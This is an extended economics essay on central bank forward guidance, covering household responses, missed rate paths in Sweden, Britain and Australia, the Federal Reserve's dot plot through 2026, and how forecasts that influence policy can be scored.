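All these figures describe people who had just read the message. Coibion and colleagues point out that the experiment can't show how many would come across it on their own, and they cite a study that found no change in European households' inflation expectations around the European Central Bank's first forward guidance. Suppose one household in ten hears an announcement and moves a fifth of the way towards it. The average household then moves 2% of the way, so the part of α in the response map that works directly through households would be about 0.02.

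### What people did with their money

Beliefs matter here only if they change what people buy. Over the months following the 2018 experiment, people whose inflation forecasts were one percentage point higher because of what they had read spent about 0.9% more on the goods that Nielsen tracks. But they were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to buy a house, a car or another expensive item.

In the 2019 experiment, people who came to believe the real interest rate was one percentage point lower were 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points more likely to buy a car or another large item within six months. That is a big effect, since only 7.1% of households reported any such purchase. The change in belief had no clear effect on everyday spending.

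The two results on large purchases go in opposite directions. Higher expected inflation lowers the real rate, so the people in 2018 who expected more inflation should have bought more cars, but they bought fewer. One possible reason is that many households associate inflation with hard times. When the economists told people in 2018 that unemployment was lower than they had thought, those people lowered their inflation forecasts, whereas most economists would expect a strong job market to raise inflation. News about mortgage rates can make credit look cheaper without suggesting hard times. If this is right, a central bank that convinced the public that inflation was coming might lead people to buy more groceries and fewer cars, which isn't the effect that the promise in Eggertsson and Woodford's model is supposed to have.

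### Why people stop paying attention

Ignoring a central bank can be sensible. Pfäuti (2021), in *Inflation*, measures attention by how much people revise their forecasts when inflation surprises them. If they expect any change in inflation to last, the rule is

new forecast = old forecast + γ × (actual inflation − old forecast),

where γ is attention, between 0 and 1. For the average forecast in a long-running survey of American consumers, Pfäuti estimates that γ fell from 0.75 before 1990 to 0.31 afterwards. Suppose people expect inflation of 2% and it turns out to be 4%. With the earlier figure they would raise their forecast to 3.5%, and with the later one only to about 2.6%. Attention fell among professional forecasters too, from 0.70 to 0.41.

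In Pfäuti's model, following inflation takes effort, so people do it only if mistakes would do them enough harm. The best level of attention is 1 − c/σ², or zero if that is negative, where σ is the typical size of swings in inflation, and c is higher when information takes more effort to get and when swings in inflation don't last. If c is 1, a fall in σ from 2 points to 1.2 lowers attention from 0.75 to 0.31, and below 1 point people stop following inflation altogether. A central bank that keeps inflation steady therefore gives people a reason to stop listening to it.

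This weakens guidance at the lower bound, where the bank needs people to expect inflation that hasn't happened yet. Inattentive people revise their forecasts only a little even after inflation has started to rise, so the real rate stays too high for longer. Pfäuti calculates that the best inflation target would be two to three percentage points higher than if people were fully rational, because a bank that can't rely on promises needs more room to cut rates. The formula also implies that people start paying attention again when inflation becomes volatile, which is when a central bank's forecasts are most likely to be wrong.

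### People who never hear the forecast

The FOMC can affect a family that has never heard of it. If traders believe that the policy rate will stay low, banks can raise money cheaply for several years and offer cheaper fixed-rate mortgages, which the family then takes. Guidance also affects companies that issue bonds, as Campbell, Evans and colleagues found that the yields they pay respond to it.

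In Australia, for example, the central bank cut its policy rate to 0.25% on 19 March 2020, during the pandemic. It said the rate would stay there until the economy had made progress towards full employment and inflation was heading sustainably back to target, and that it would hold the yield on three-year government bonds at about the same level. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA’s Approach to Forward Guidance*, three-year yields fell by 0.24 percentage points that day. Lenders cut their fixed mortgage rates well below their variable rates for the first time, and the share of new home loans at fixed rates peaked at close to 45%. By March 2022, when fixed rates had climbed far above variable ones, the share was down to about 20%. The central bank also lent to commercial banks at low three-year rates and bought bonds, and it doesn't try to estimate how much of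 the effect came from guidance alone.

Household surveys therefore don't show that guidance does nothing, but lenders can pass on only part of the effect that the early models predicted. Coibion and colleagues simulate a quarter-point rate cut announced a year ahead in a widely used model, with the policy rate fixed until then. The ten-year interest rate falls by only 0.01 percentage points, while expected inflation rises by six times as much. Most of the extra spending in the model therefore depends on households themselves expecting higher prices, which lenders can't do for them. Many households are also slow to refinance when rates fall.

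The reply also depends on traders continuing to believe the bank. In several countries they stopped.

### Missed paths in Sweden, Britain and Australia

| Central bank | Guidance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Riksbank, September 2011 | Policy rate to rise from 2% over the next three years | Cuts from December 2011, to 0.25% by July 2014 |
| Bank of England, August 2013 | No rise from 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%, which the bank expected in 2016 | Unemployment below 7% by early 2014, but no rise until November 2017 |
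| Reserve Bank of Australia, February 2021 | No rise expected until 2024 at the earliest | First rise in May 2022 |
| Riksbank, February 2022 | First rise expected in 2024 | First rise in April 2022 |

The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, has published a path for its own policy rate since 2007 and describes it as a forecast, not a promise. Investors have treated it as a forecast too. In September 2011 the path showed the rate rising, but market prices implied that it would fall, and it did. Lars Svensson, who had defended central bank disclosure against Morris and Shin, was a deputy governor at the time and repeatedly voted for a lower path. After the rate went below zero in 2015, the bank kept publishing paths that showed it rising soon, and kept postponing the rise until December 2018.

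The bank's 2011 path was a poor forecast, and hardly anyone in the markets mistook it for a promise. Investors had a different view of the economy and expected the bank to adopt it eventually. The bank could have made the path come true by raising the rate, but inflation was falling well below its 2% target, and higher rates would have pushed it lower still.

The pandemic led the Riksbank to err in the other direction, with forecasts that were too low. Until September 2021 it forecast that the rate would stay at zero for the whole forecast period of about three years. From November 2021 to February 2022 it forecast a first rise in 2024, but it raised the rate on 28 April 2022.

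On 7 August 2013, soon after Mark Carney became governor, the Bank of England said it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment fell from 7.8% to 7%, unless inflation or financial stability became a concern. Officials stressed that 7% was a threshold for considering a rise and would not trigger one automatically. They expected unemployment to take about three years to reach it, but companies hired much faster than expected, and unemployment was below 7% within months. In February 2014 the bank replaced the threshold with a vaguer description of how much spare capacity was left in the economy.

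The bank kept its promise not to raise its rate before unemployment fell to 7%. It cut the rate in August 2016, after the vote to leave the European Union, and did not raise it until November 2017. Anyone who had concluded in 2013 that rates would stay low until at least 2016 was right, although the unemployment forecast behind that conclusion was badly wrong. Unemployment also proved a poor measure of when the economy would need higher rates. These failures hurt the bank's reputation. After Carney hinted in June 2014 that rates might rise sooner than markets expected, a member of Parliament compared the bank to an "unreliable boyfriend."

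The Australian bank first tied its guidance to conditions, saying it would not raise its rate until inflation was sustainably between 2% and 3%. In November 2020, when it cut the rate to 0.1%, it added that it did not expect an increase for at least three years, and in February 2021 it changed this to "until 2024 at the earliest." The bank based that year on its forecasts for wages and inflation. But it repeated the year for months, and a year is easier to remember than a set of conditions.

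By late 2021 traders no longer believed the Reserve Bank of Australia's guidance that it expected no rate rise until 2024. According to the Bank of Melbourne's *RBA Paves the Way for Earlier Rate Hikes* (2021), markets had fully priced in almost four rises for 2022 before the central bank met on 2 November. At that meeting the bank dropped its target for three-year yields and removed 2024 from its statement as the expected date of a rise, though its governor said rates might still not rise until then. The bank raised the rate by 0.25 percentage points on 3 May 2022 and by another 0.50 in June.

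In its review, the Reserve Bank of Australia concedes that many people took its guidance as a promise and thought the bank had broken it, with "considerable reputational damage." It says it didn't correct them earlier because its board, which had considered describing the uncertainty more fully, feared that this would confuse the message and weaken its effect. The yield target also constrained the bank, because a bank that holds three-year yields near zero can't easily announce that it may raise its policy rate within three years. The Bank of Canada had no such target, and in April 2021 it moved its own expected date forward from 2023 to the second half of 2022.

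The review deals mostly with how the bank communicated, but stating the conditions more clearly would not have made the forecast accurate. The first rate rise came about twenty months before the earliest date the bank had thought likely, because the bank, like the Riksbank and the Federal Reserve, had not foreseen how fast inflation would climb. So the Australian guidance was a poor forecast that people also heard as a promise, and each problem made the other worse. When the bank published its review in November 2022, The New Daily (2022) reported that the bank would avoid naming dates in future but did not rule them out, since it still thought the guidance had helped early in the pandemic.

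### Believers and sceptics

Goy, Hommes and Mavromatis (2018), in *Forward Guidance and the Role of Central Bank Credibility under Heterogeneous Beliefs*, model how a central bank gains and loses its audience. Believers expect the bank to hit its targets, and they adopt its forecasts when it gives guidance. Everyone else, whom we can call sceptics, ignores the bank and adjusts their own forecasts towards whatever happened last. Each quarter people compare how well the two methods have just done, and more of them use the one with the smaller errors:

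share of believers = 1 / (1 + exp[b × (B − S)])

B and S are the squared errors of believers and sceptics, and b measures how readily people switch.

A simplified version shows how one missed forecast leads to another. Suppose inflation starts at 0%, the bank forecasts 2% every quarter, and sceptics expect the same inflation as last quarter. Actual inflation is the average of people's expectations. Half of people start as believers, and b is 1. The last two columns of the table add a fall in oil prices that lowers inflation by 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter only.

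| Quarter | Believers, no shock | Inflation, no shock | Believers, with shock | Inflation, with shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00% | 50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.50% | 12% | 0.68% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.75% | 15% | 0.88% |
| 4 | 50% | 1.88% | 23% | 1.14% |

The bank publishes the same forecast in both cases, and the direct effect of cheaper oil lasts one quarter. But after the miss, most believers stop trusting the bank. With fewer believers, the next forecast does less to bring about the inflation it predicts, so it misses by more than it otherwise would. The share of believers serves as α in the response map, except that α now depends on the bank's recent accuracy.

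An optimistic forecast helps more at first but loses the bank more trust if it fails. If the bank had been more cautious and forecast 1% in the first quarter, inflation would have been 0% instead of 0.5%, but 27% of people would still have believed the bank afterwards, compared with 12%.

In the full model, the bank estimates its forecasts from past data, and its errors in forecasting the next quarter's inflation are only about 15% smaller than the sceptics'. If nobody believes the bank, its guidance has no effect. If there are enough pessimistic sceptics, their expectations can cause the slump they expect. The published version, *Forward guidance and the role of central bank credibility under heterogeneous beliefs* (2022), reports that Delphic and Odyssean guidance both make recovery from such a slump more likely. Odyssean guidance alone appears more powerful, but it makes the economy more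 volatile afterwards, which leaves people worse off.

Guidance may do harm among people who doubt the bank, rather than simply being ignored. In *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues (2019) consider people who hear that rates will stay low but disagree about why. Those who take it as a promise of easier policy become more optimistic, but the others become too pessimistic.

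Traders in Sweden and Australia behaved much as Goy and colleagues assume, dropping the bank's forecast when other evidence looked better. Public discussion in Australia still centred on 2024 after traders had begun to doubt that date, so in this case households stuck with the forecast longer. The model also can't account for what happened next, because its bank keeps a promise of low rates unless inflation rises too far, and people judge the bank only by last quarter's errors. Someone who remembers one date and took out a mortgage because of it doesn't compare forecast errors every quarter, and finds out that the forecast was wrong when the rate goes up.

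## The Federal Reserve's dot plot from 2012 to 2026

In Australia, public discussion reduced the central bank's guidance to a single year. Traders and journalists usually reduce the Federal Reserve's dot plot to the median, although the plot contains up to 19 opinions about each year. The FOMC has never voted on the median, which isn't strictly a forecast of what the committee will do.

### How to read the chart

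Four times a year, each FOMC participant projects growth, unemployment, inflation and the policy rate for the current year, the next two or three years and the longer run. The participants are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. Only 12 of these 19 people vote at any one meeting. The Fed publishes the results as the Summary of Economic Projections, which includes the dot plot for the policy rate. Each dot is one unnamed participant's figure for the end of one year. A target range is plotted at its midpoint, so 3.5% to 3.75% appears as 3.625%.

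According to the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), participants base their projections on their own assessment of "appropriate monetary policy," the path for the policy rate that each thinks would best achieve full employment and stable prices. A participant who wants the rate to reach 4.5% but expects her colleagues to stop at 4% puts her dot at 4.5%. Her inflation projection is a conditional forecast that also assumes a 4.5% rate, so it may be lower than the inflation she actually expects.

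People can favor a rate quite different from the one they expect the committee to project. Before the June 2026 meeting, Duke University (2026) asked former Fed officials and staff about both. They put the appropriate rate for the end of the year at 3.84% but expected the median dot to be 3.60%.

The median gives the chair's dot the same weight as the dot of a regional president who has no vote that year. The median dot may also belong to a different person in each year of the chart, so the three-year median path may not match any participant's own projections.

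Readers can't match a rate dot to its author's view of the economy either. Suppose two participants both project a rate of 4.1%. One expects 3.5% inflation and would respond in the usual way, while the other expects 3% but wants to respond more forcefully. If inflation comes in at 3%, the first will want a lower rate than her dot and the second will not. Investors could anticipate this if they knew which inflation forecast went with each dot. But *Thoughts on the FOMC's Monetary Policy Strategy Review*, from the economics blog Money and Banking, explains that the Fed publishes each participant's linked answers only after five years. Until then, readers see separate, anonymous sets of interest rates and inflation forecasts, and cannot work out the policy rule that connects them.

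### The release of 17 June 2026

The policy rate was between 3.5% and 3.75% when the FOMC published its June 2026 projections. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, reported that the chart had 18 dots for the end of the year instead of the full 19 because Kevin Warsh, at his first meeting as chair, had not submitted one.

| Policy rate projected for the end of 2026 | Number of dots |
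|---|---|
| Below the current range | 1 |
| Unchanged | 8 |
| One quarter-point rise | 3 |
| More than one quarter-point rise | 6 |

The St. Louis Fed's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Fed Funds Rate, Median* (2026) explains that when the number of dots is even, the median is the average of the middle two. The ninth-lowest dot was at 3.625%, which meant no change, and the tenth-lowest was at 3.875%, which meant one rise. Their average is 3.75%, which the Fed published as 3.8%. No participant had projected that rate, because the dots mark the middle of ranges that move in quarter-point steps.

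Warsh chose not to submit a dot, which left the median, the committee's most-quoted number, halfway between 3.6% and 3.9%. If he had projected a hold or a cut, the median would have been 3.6% and the headlines would have been about unchanged rates. If he had projected a rise, it would have been 3.9%.

The St. Louis Fed's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026) shows that the median projection for the policy rate at the end of 2026 had risen from 3.4% in March to 3.8%. The median for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, had risen from 2.7% to 3.3%, and the median for growth had fallen slightly. Officials as a group probably wanted higher rates because they expected more inflation, but this may not explain why nine participants wanted a rise and nine did not. They may have disagreed about inflation, or about how to respond to it.

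In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), most participants described circumstances in which inflation would soon start to fall, and almost all of these thought the rate should then be held or eventually lowered. Most also described circumstances in which inflation would persist, and almost all of these thought some tightening would then be needed. Many participants evidently held both views. But the chart shows only what each person considers most likely, so 18 people who were all unsure could have produced 18 identical dots. Money and Banking and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed when it introduced the dots, both favor having participants also publish how they would respond to specific scenarios.

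### How far the dots move markets

An event study of the dots has to start with what investors expected. In early June 2026, 61 banks, investment firms and other companies predicted the medians in the New York Fed's *Survey of Market Expectations* (2026). The table shows their predictions alongside the March medians, also from the St. Louis Fed, and the rates that Duke's former officials considered appropriate.

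| End of year | March median | Firms' expected June median | Former officials' appropriate rate | Published June median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.4% | 3.63% | 3.84% | 3.8% |
| 2027 | 3.1% | 3.38% | 3.63% | 3.6% |
| 2028 | 3.1% | 3.13% | 3.45% | 3.4% |

The published medians were higher than the firms expected by about an eighth of a point for 2026 and a quarter of a point for each later year, but they almost exactly matched what the former officials would have chosen. The former officials no longer saw the staff's secret forecasts, so public data seem to have been enough to reach the committee's view. However, they expected the committee's median for each year to be at least 0.2 points lower than it was. This is the pattern Bauer and Swanson describe, in which outsiders see the same news as the Fed but underestimate how strongly it will respond. If that is what happened, investors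 learned more from the June dots about the policy rule than about the economy. One release isn't enough to establish this, but this explanation fits better than the idea that the Fed knew something others didn't.

Investors responded to the announcement. Just before it, according to the minutes, market prices implied one rate rise by the middle of 2027. Later that day, Saphir reported that markets saw a strong likelihood of a rise by September. The dots were only part of the news, because the FOMC had also shortened its statement and removed a hint that its next move would be a cut, and Warsh gave his first press conference.

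Earlier releases have the same problem. In June 2021 the FOMC left its rate unchanged, but the median rate projection for the end of 2023 rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the five-year government yield rose by about 0.1 percentage points that day. In December 2024 the committee cut its rate by a quarter point, as investors expected, while the median for the end of 2025 rose from 3.4% to 3.9%. Ten-year yields rose by about 0.1 points and the S&P 500 fell by almost 3%. Good news about the economy should have raised share prices, so investors clearly took this as news of tighter policy. But the committee had also raised its inflation projection for 2025 from 2.1% to 2.5%. Since the Fed releases all these numbers at once, even price changes over a very short window can't show which one investors reacted to.

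The economist Sebastian Hillenbrand has made a much larger claim about the Fed's influence on long-term rates. He added up the changes in US government yields over the three days around each FOMC meeting. These windows cover only about a tenth of trading days, but they account for the entire fall in long-term yields since the 1980s. On all other days, rises and falls cancelled out. He argues that investors learn from the Fed where interest rates will eventually settle, and he links movements in yields to the longer-run dots, which show the rate each participant expects once temporary shocks have passed. The median of these dots fell from 4.25% in January 2012 to 2.5% in 2019.

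This result is striking and hard to put down to chance. But the dots began only in 2012, after most of the fall in yields, so they can explain only the last part of it. The timing also doesn't show that the Fed caused the fall. If slower growth and longer lives were pushing rates down anyway, investors may simply have noticed this at the meetings. Investors may also have repeatedly underestimated how far the Fed would cut rates in recessions. And if the Fed was partly reading its own influence in the bond market, as in the hall-of-mirrors model, investors learned less from the Fed than they thought.

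### The dots of 2021

Critics of the dot plot usually begin with 2021. The table shows the medians that the FOMC published that year and what followed.

| Published | Policy rate, end of 2022 | Policy rate, end of 2023 | Inflation in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| June 2021 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| September 2021 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| December 2021 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
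| Outcome | 4.4% | 5.4% | Nearly 6% |

Even in December 2021, the median rate projection for the end of 2022 was 3.5 percentage points too low. The inflation projection was too low by a little over 3 points, while the unemployment projection of 3.5% was almost exactly right. If the FOMC usually raises its rate by about one point for each extra point of inflation, the inflation error explains nearly the whole miss in the rate projection.

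Private economists who had published no interest-rate path and had no promise to protect also wrongly expected inflation to fall back to 2–3% in 2022. This is the best reason to think the dots mainly recorded a shared error.

Money and Banking nevertheless argues that policymakers delayed raising rates in 2021 and 2022 to protect the credibility of their commitment to keep rates low. That may well be true, but the commitment was in the FOMC's statement, not in the dots. From September 2020 the statement tied the first rate rise to full employment and to inflation that had reached 2% and was on track to exceed it for some time. The committee also wanted to stop buying bonds before it raised its rate, and it finished buying them only in March 2022. By late 2021 inflation was far above 2%, but officials could still argue that employment hadn't recovered. An official who felt bound in December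 2021 was therefore more likely to feel bound by the statement than by her June dot, which she had already revised.

Norway and New Zealand, whose central banks publish their own rate paths, raised rates in September and October 2021, before most other rich countries. Publishing a path evidently doesn't prevent a central bank from acting early. Sweden, whose central bank also publishes one, waited until April 2022, a month after the Fed. These are only a few cases, and New Zealand was particularly worried about house prices, so the comparison can't rule out that the dots delayed the Fed by a few months.

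Better evidence should be available soon, when the Fed publishes the linked projections for 2021. Researchers can then check whether officials who had projected low rates were slower to change their minds than colleagues with the same inflation forecast.

### The dispute over publishing them

Defenders argue that people can prepare for a policy they understand. According to Saphir, Fed officials credit their increasingly open communication with making policy more effective. If investors know that higher inflation will lead to higher policy rates, mortgage rates begin to rise as soon as a bad inflation report comes out, so some of the tightening happens before the committee meets. Money and Banking describes the ideal as a system in which investors respond to economic data and the committee's decisions surprise nobody.

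On this view, the chart's faults are a reason to improve it. In a Brookings survey of Fed watchers (2026), Peter Ireland of Boston College thought the projections displayed individual views well and saw little value in making them longer or more complex. Eric Swanson, who argued alongside Bauer against a large information effect, recommended publishing them eight times a year, after every meeting, instead of four. Another respondent wanted the Fed to link each participant's forecasts without revealing names, which is also Money and Banking's main proposal.

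According to Saphir, Warsh has long argued that forward guidance locks policymakers into a path without enough regard for new data. He has also argued, much as Morris, Shin and Tong did, that too much guidance makes market prices less informative for the central bank.

Steil and Schuster (2026) argue in *Why the Fed’s Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse* that publishing a rate forecast could lock officials in by giving them an incentive to vote for it later, even after new data have discredited it. If an official projected a cut in March and voted against it in September, she would have to admit she was wrong, and investors who had planned around the cut would lose money. Steil and Schuster also point out that the median inflation projections for two and three years ahead are nearly always almost exactly 2%, the Fed's target. They conclude that the projections express what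 officials want to happen.

They are right, but this follows from the Fed's definition of the projections, in which each participant assumes the policy she considers appropriate. If she expected inflation to be 3% in three years under that policy, she would presumably prefer a different one. The third-year projection is therefore weak evidence of where inflation will be, though readers who don't know the definition could easily think otherwise.

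Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, agrees with Warsh that the dot plot is more trouble than it is worth, partly because the Fed has been a poor forecaster. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the dots lock officials in. If officials voted to make their dots come true, the dots would be accurate however badly they had judged the economy. But the rate at the end of 2022 was more than four percentage points above the path published in March 2021. The dots may have slowed officials' response, but they can't have prevented it for long.

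The 2026 projections also didn't stop the committee from changing course. In March the median dot implied a policy rate a quarter point below the range still in force in June. By September the committee had voted unanimously to raise the rate. Warsh had made it easier for his colleagues to change course when he joked in June that they had submitted their dots with pencils that had big erasers, but the March dots date from before he took over.

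### What changed under Warsh

Warsh told reporters on 17 June that he had encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting projections, but had withheld his own because of his views on the exercise "at least as it is currently structured." He also announced a task force of Fed staff and outside experts to review the Fed's communications, including the dots. *Fed’s Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (Derby, 2026) reported that it is one of five, with the others covering the Fed's bond holdings, approach to inflation, use of data, and productivity and jobs. Warsh expected the groups to give a first account of their thinking in the autumn and most of them to finish by the end of the year. He said he wouldn't be surprised if the Fed had a new communications framework by then.

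The statement changed immediately. According to the minutes, a majority of participants saw advantages in a shorter statement, and most wanted to drop the wording that had suggested the next move would be a cut. All 12 voters approved the new version, which has seven sentences. The first six give the decision and describe the economy, and the last is "The Committee will deliver price stability." The Committee is promising a result without indicating what interest rate it will take.

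Removing guidance can also be a form of guidance. Investors who had expected a cut learned in June that the committee no longer leaned that way. Warsh gave further guidance at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole in August. He recalled in September having said there that the committee must be confident that underlying inflation was moving towards 2% "clearly and at sufficient speed." He called this a commitment to a discipline, not a decision. It was Delphic guidance without a date or a number, but anyone who had seen the summer's inflation figures could guess what it implied.

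By the September meeting, investors thought a quarter-point rise very likely. The Fed's September minutes attribute the shift in expectations partly to the FOMC's communications and partly to inflation data. On 16 September the committee raised its target range to 3.75% to 4%. The Fed had taken guidance out of its statement, but its chair, Warsh, still announced an interest-rate path at his press conference by reading out the medians of his colleagues' projections. He again submitted no projection of his own. The median policy rate was 4.1% for the end of both 2026 and 2027, which meant one more quarter-point rise by December and no further change in 2027.

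In October the committee left the rate unchanged by a vote of 10 to 2. Lisa Cook, a governor, and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted another rise. In *Interrogating confusion at the Fed*, Claudia Sahm (2026) agreed with the two dissenters but was more troubled by how badly the Fed had explained itself. In August she had advised readers to ignore Warsh's press conferences and rely on the minutes. Now she advised them to ignore the minutes and the statement too, and follow John Williams, president of the New York Fed and vice chair of the FOMC. Williams had given what she considered clear and accurate guidance in a speech on 29 September, and the October statement echoed his call to gather more information.

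Sahm's main example is an interview with Tom Barkin, president of the Richmond Fed, who said after the October meeting that the committee had signalled a "gradual approach" in September. She found nothing about gradualism in the September statement, press conference or minutes. The September dots did contain a hint, though, because they showed one more rise with two meetings left, which meant a pause at one of them. Readers who took Warsh's view of the dots would have ignored the only official publication that hinted at gradualism.

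Sahm's advice is one economist's judgement, and it doesn't show how many investors now follow Williams. But it fits the coordination view. Investors still want to know what others expect the Fed to do, so they look for another common reference point when the chair stops providing one. If most of them choose Williams, his speeches become the public signal, but the Fed's guidance may do less to align their expectations if some choose Barkin instead. Sahm also objects on democratic grounds, because she thinks the Fed owes the public clear reasons for its decisions in return for the independence Congress gave it.

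### Measuring the effect of less guidance

If guidance reduces uncertainty, removing it should make interest rates more volatile and forecasts more varied. Some measures rose after June. According to the minutes, yields on two- to ten-year government bonds rose by about 0.35 percentage points between the July and September meetings, and market measures of expected volatility in longer-term rates increased somewhat. The official who manages the Fed's market operations reported considerable uncertainty about the policy rate at longer horizons.

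But uncertainty about the policy path had already risen between the April and June meetings, before Warsh changed anything. A war with Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz and driven up the price of oil. The two sides announced an agreement shortly before the June meeting, but tensions rose again over the summer. The September minutes also attribute higher yields partly to the Treasury's bond buybacks and to heavy borrowing by companies building AI data centres. Any of these could have made rates harder to predict.

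Investors had also expected the change. In the New York Fed's survey in early June, many firms expected the FOMC to drop or adjust its hint about cuts, and some expected it to end forward guidance altogether. Several thought Warsh might not submit a projection. Market prices may therefore have reflected part of the effect before 17 June, and comparing the weeks on either side of that date would miss that part.

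Disagreement among forecasters is a poor measure of uncertainty. In the June survey, the middle half of firms all gave "no change" as the most likely policy rate after the December meeting, so by that measure they didn't disagree at all. Yet the firms surveyed put, on average, only a 43% chance on the rate being in its current range at the end of the year, and a 30% chance on a higher one. More varied answers in a later survey could mean that firms had become less certain, or only that they had stopped giving the same best guess.

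Comparing the United States with other countries would remove some of the effect of the oil shock. Between the start of the war and the June meeting, two-year yields rose by similar amounts in many advanced economies, so a later rise in volatility only in the United States would need a domestic explanation. That explanation might not be the loss of guidance, because investors have to learn any new chair's policy rule, and Warsh introduced his at the same meeting where he cut back the guidance that might have explained it.

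## Can a forecaster that moves outcomes be scored honestly?

The FOMC's 2021 projections underestimated the rise in inflation so badly that the error was obvious. Smaller errors are harder to judge because a central bank uses its inflation forecasts to decide whether to try to change inflation.

Suppose the bank's staff expect inflation of 4% next year if the policy rate stays at 3%. The committee responds by raising the rate to 5%, and inflation comes in at 3.2%. The forecast missed by 0.8 points, but the staff may have been nearly right about what would have happened at 3%. Nobody can check, because the rate didn't stay there.

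### The interest rate behind an inflation forecast

Every inflation forecast depends on an assumption about the policy rate. A central bank can assume that the rate will stay where it is, follow the path investors expect, or follow the path the bank itself intends. All three forecasts in the table are based on the same view of the economy, in which each extra percentage point on the policy rate lowers next year's inflation by half a percentage point.

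| Assumed policy rate | Inflation forecast | Miss if the rate is 5% and inflation is 3.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, unchanged | 4.0% | 0.8 points too high |
| 4%, as investors expect | 3.5% | 0.3 points too high |
| 5%, as the bank intends | 3.0% | 0.2 points too low |

Only the last miss measures the staff's mistake directly. To judge the other two forecasts, an outsider would have to know how strongly the policy rate affects inflation, which the staff might have got wrong.

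A forecast that assumes a constant policy rate is easy to understand and shows why the central bank might need to act. The Bank of England publishes one alongside its main forecast (Bernanke 2025, *Improving Fed communications*). But when investors expect the rate to change, bond yields and exchange rates already reflect that expectation, so a forecast that combines today's yields with a constant policy rate has inconsistent assumptions.

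Basing the forecast on the interest-rate path that markets expect, as policymakers at the Bank of Japan do, removes the contradiction, but it also turns the forecast into a hint about the policy rate. If a bank with a 2% inflation target forecasts 3.5% inflation on the market's path, investors can infer that the bank thinks they expect too few rate rises.

Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* describes central banks, such as Sweden's Riksbank, that base their projections on how they intend to set interest rates. His *Forward Guidance by Inflation-Targeting Central Banks* (2013) argues that publishing the intended path is a natural next step. This approach gives outsiders the fairest test of the bank's accuracy, but it makes the inflation forecast less informative. Like the FOMC's longer-range projections, the forecast is nearly always close to the target,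 so readers must look at the interest-rate path to see how much inflationary pressure the bank expects.

The Greenbook, the Federal Reserve staff's secret forecast, is harder to classify. Economists often treat it as conditional on an assumed rate path, but Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu point out that the staff choose this path with economic conditions in mind and then adjust the figures by judgement. If their judgement includes a guess about what the FOMC will do, nobody can say exactly which policy the forecast assumes.

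### Steering by other people's forecasts

A central bank might hope to avoid these problems by relying on private forecasts. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) considers a bank that sets its interest rate to keep private inflation forecasts at its target.

Suppose private forecasters notice wage pressures that would push inflation to 4%, and the bank has missed them. If the forecasters expect the bank to bring inflation back to 2%, they forecast 2%. The bank then sees nothing wrong and leaves its rate alone, so inflation rises to 4%. If they forecast 4% instead, the bank raises its rate and inflation falls back to 2%. Neither forecast comes true. In Bernanke and Woodford's model, strict targeting of private forecasts usually rules out a rational expectations equilibrium, in which people's forecasts are right on average given how the bank responds to them.

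Private forecasts are also an unreliable guide for a bank that offsets most, but not all, of the pressure on inflation. If everyone expects it to offset 90%, the same wage pressures raise private forecasts from 2% to only 2.2%. The bank has to multiply that 0.2-point change by ten to work out the original pressure, which also multiplies any error in the survey by ten. Bernanke and Woodford also find that rules based on forecasts can easily allow several equilibria, so that inflation depends partly on which one people expect. They conclude that a central bank can learn from private forecasts but still needs its own model of the economy.

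In *What policymakers can learn from asset prices* (2004), Bernanke later applied the same reasoning to market prices. He recommended using the market's expected policy rate to check whether investors had understood and believed the Fed, and warned against setting policy to match that rate.

### A forecaster who allows for the response

The forecaster can instead try to predict what inflation will be once the committee has responded. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu model this case and find that a forecaster who cares only about accuracy may still publish biased forecasts.

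Suppose inflation would be 5% with no change in policy, and the target is 2%. The committee reads the forecast and lowers inflation by some fraction of the gap between the forecast and the target. If the forecaster knows the fraction is one half, the right forecast is 4%. The committee then sees a gap of two points and lowers inflation by one point, to 4%.

Now suppose the committee is equally likely to do nothing or to respond to the whole gap.

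| Forecast | Inflation if the committee does nothing | Inflation if it responds fully | Average inflation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 1.00 |
| 3.8% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 0.90 |

A forecast of 4% is right on average, but one of 3.8% has a smaller squared error. The lower forecast gives the committee less to react to, so the outcome depends less on whether the committee reacts. The forecaster therefore moves its forecast towards the target, accepting a small bias to make the outcome more predictable.

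The committee in this example takes the forecast at face value. In the main version of the model, the committee knows about the forecaster's shading and corrects for it, but some bias remains. If the committee's response is too unpredictable, the simple kind of equilibrium that Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu study doesn't exist, because the forecaster always wants to shade the number more than the committee expects.

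Economists usually take a persistent bias as evidence that forecasters are irrational, or that they mind errors in one direction more than in the other. This model offers a third explanation. To motivate it, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu examine Greenbook forecasts of inflation a year ahead between 1974 and 2016. The forecasts were on average too high for some long periods and too low for others, and the direction changed more than once.

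They also estimate how much higher inflation tended to be when the forecast was one point higher. The estimate was about one point from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, and again at the end of the 1990s. By the middle of the 2000s it was below zero, and for roughly the last quarter of the sample it was indistinguishable from zero. Successful policy could produce this pattern, as could a collapse in the staff's forecasting ability. If the committee offsets every change in inflation that the staff foresee, only the changes the staff didn't foresee remain, and these are unrelated to their forecasts.

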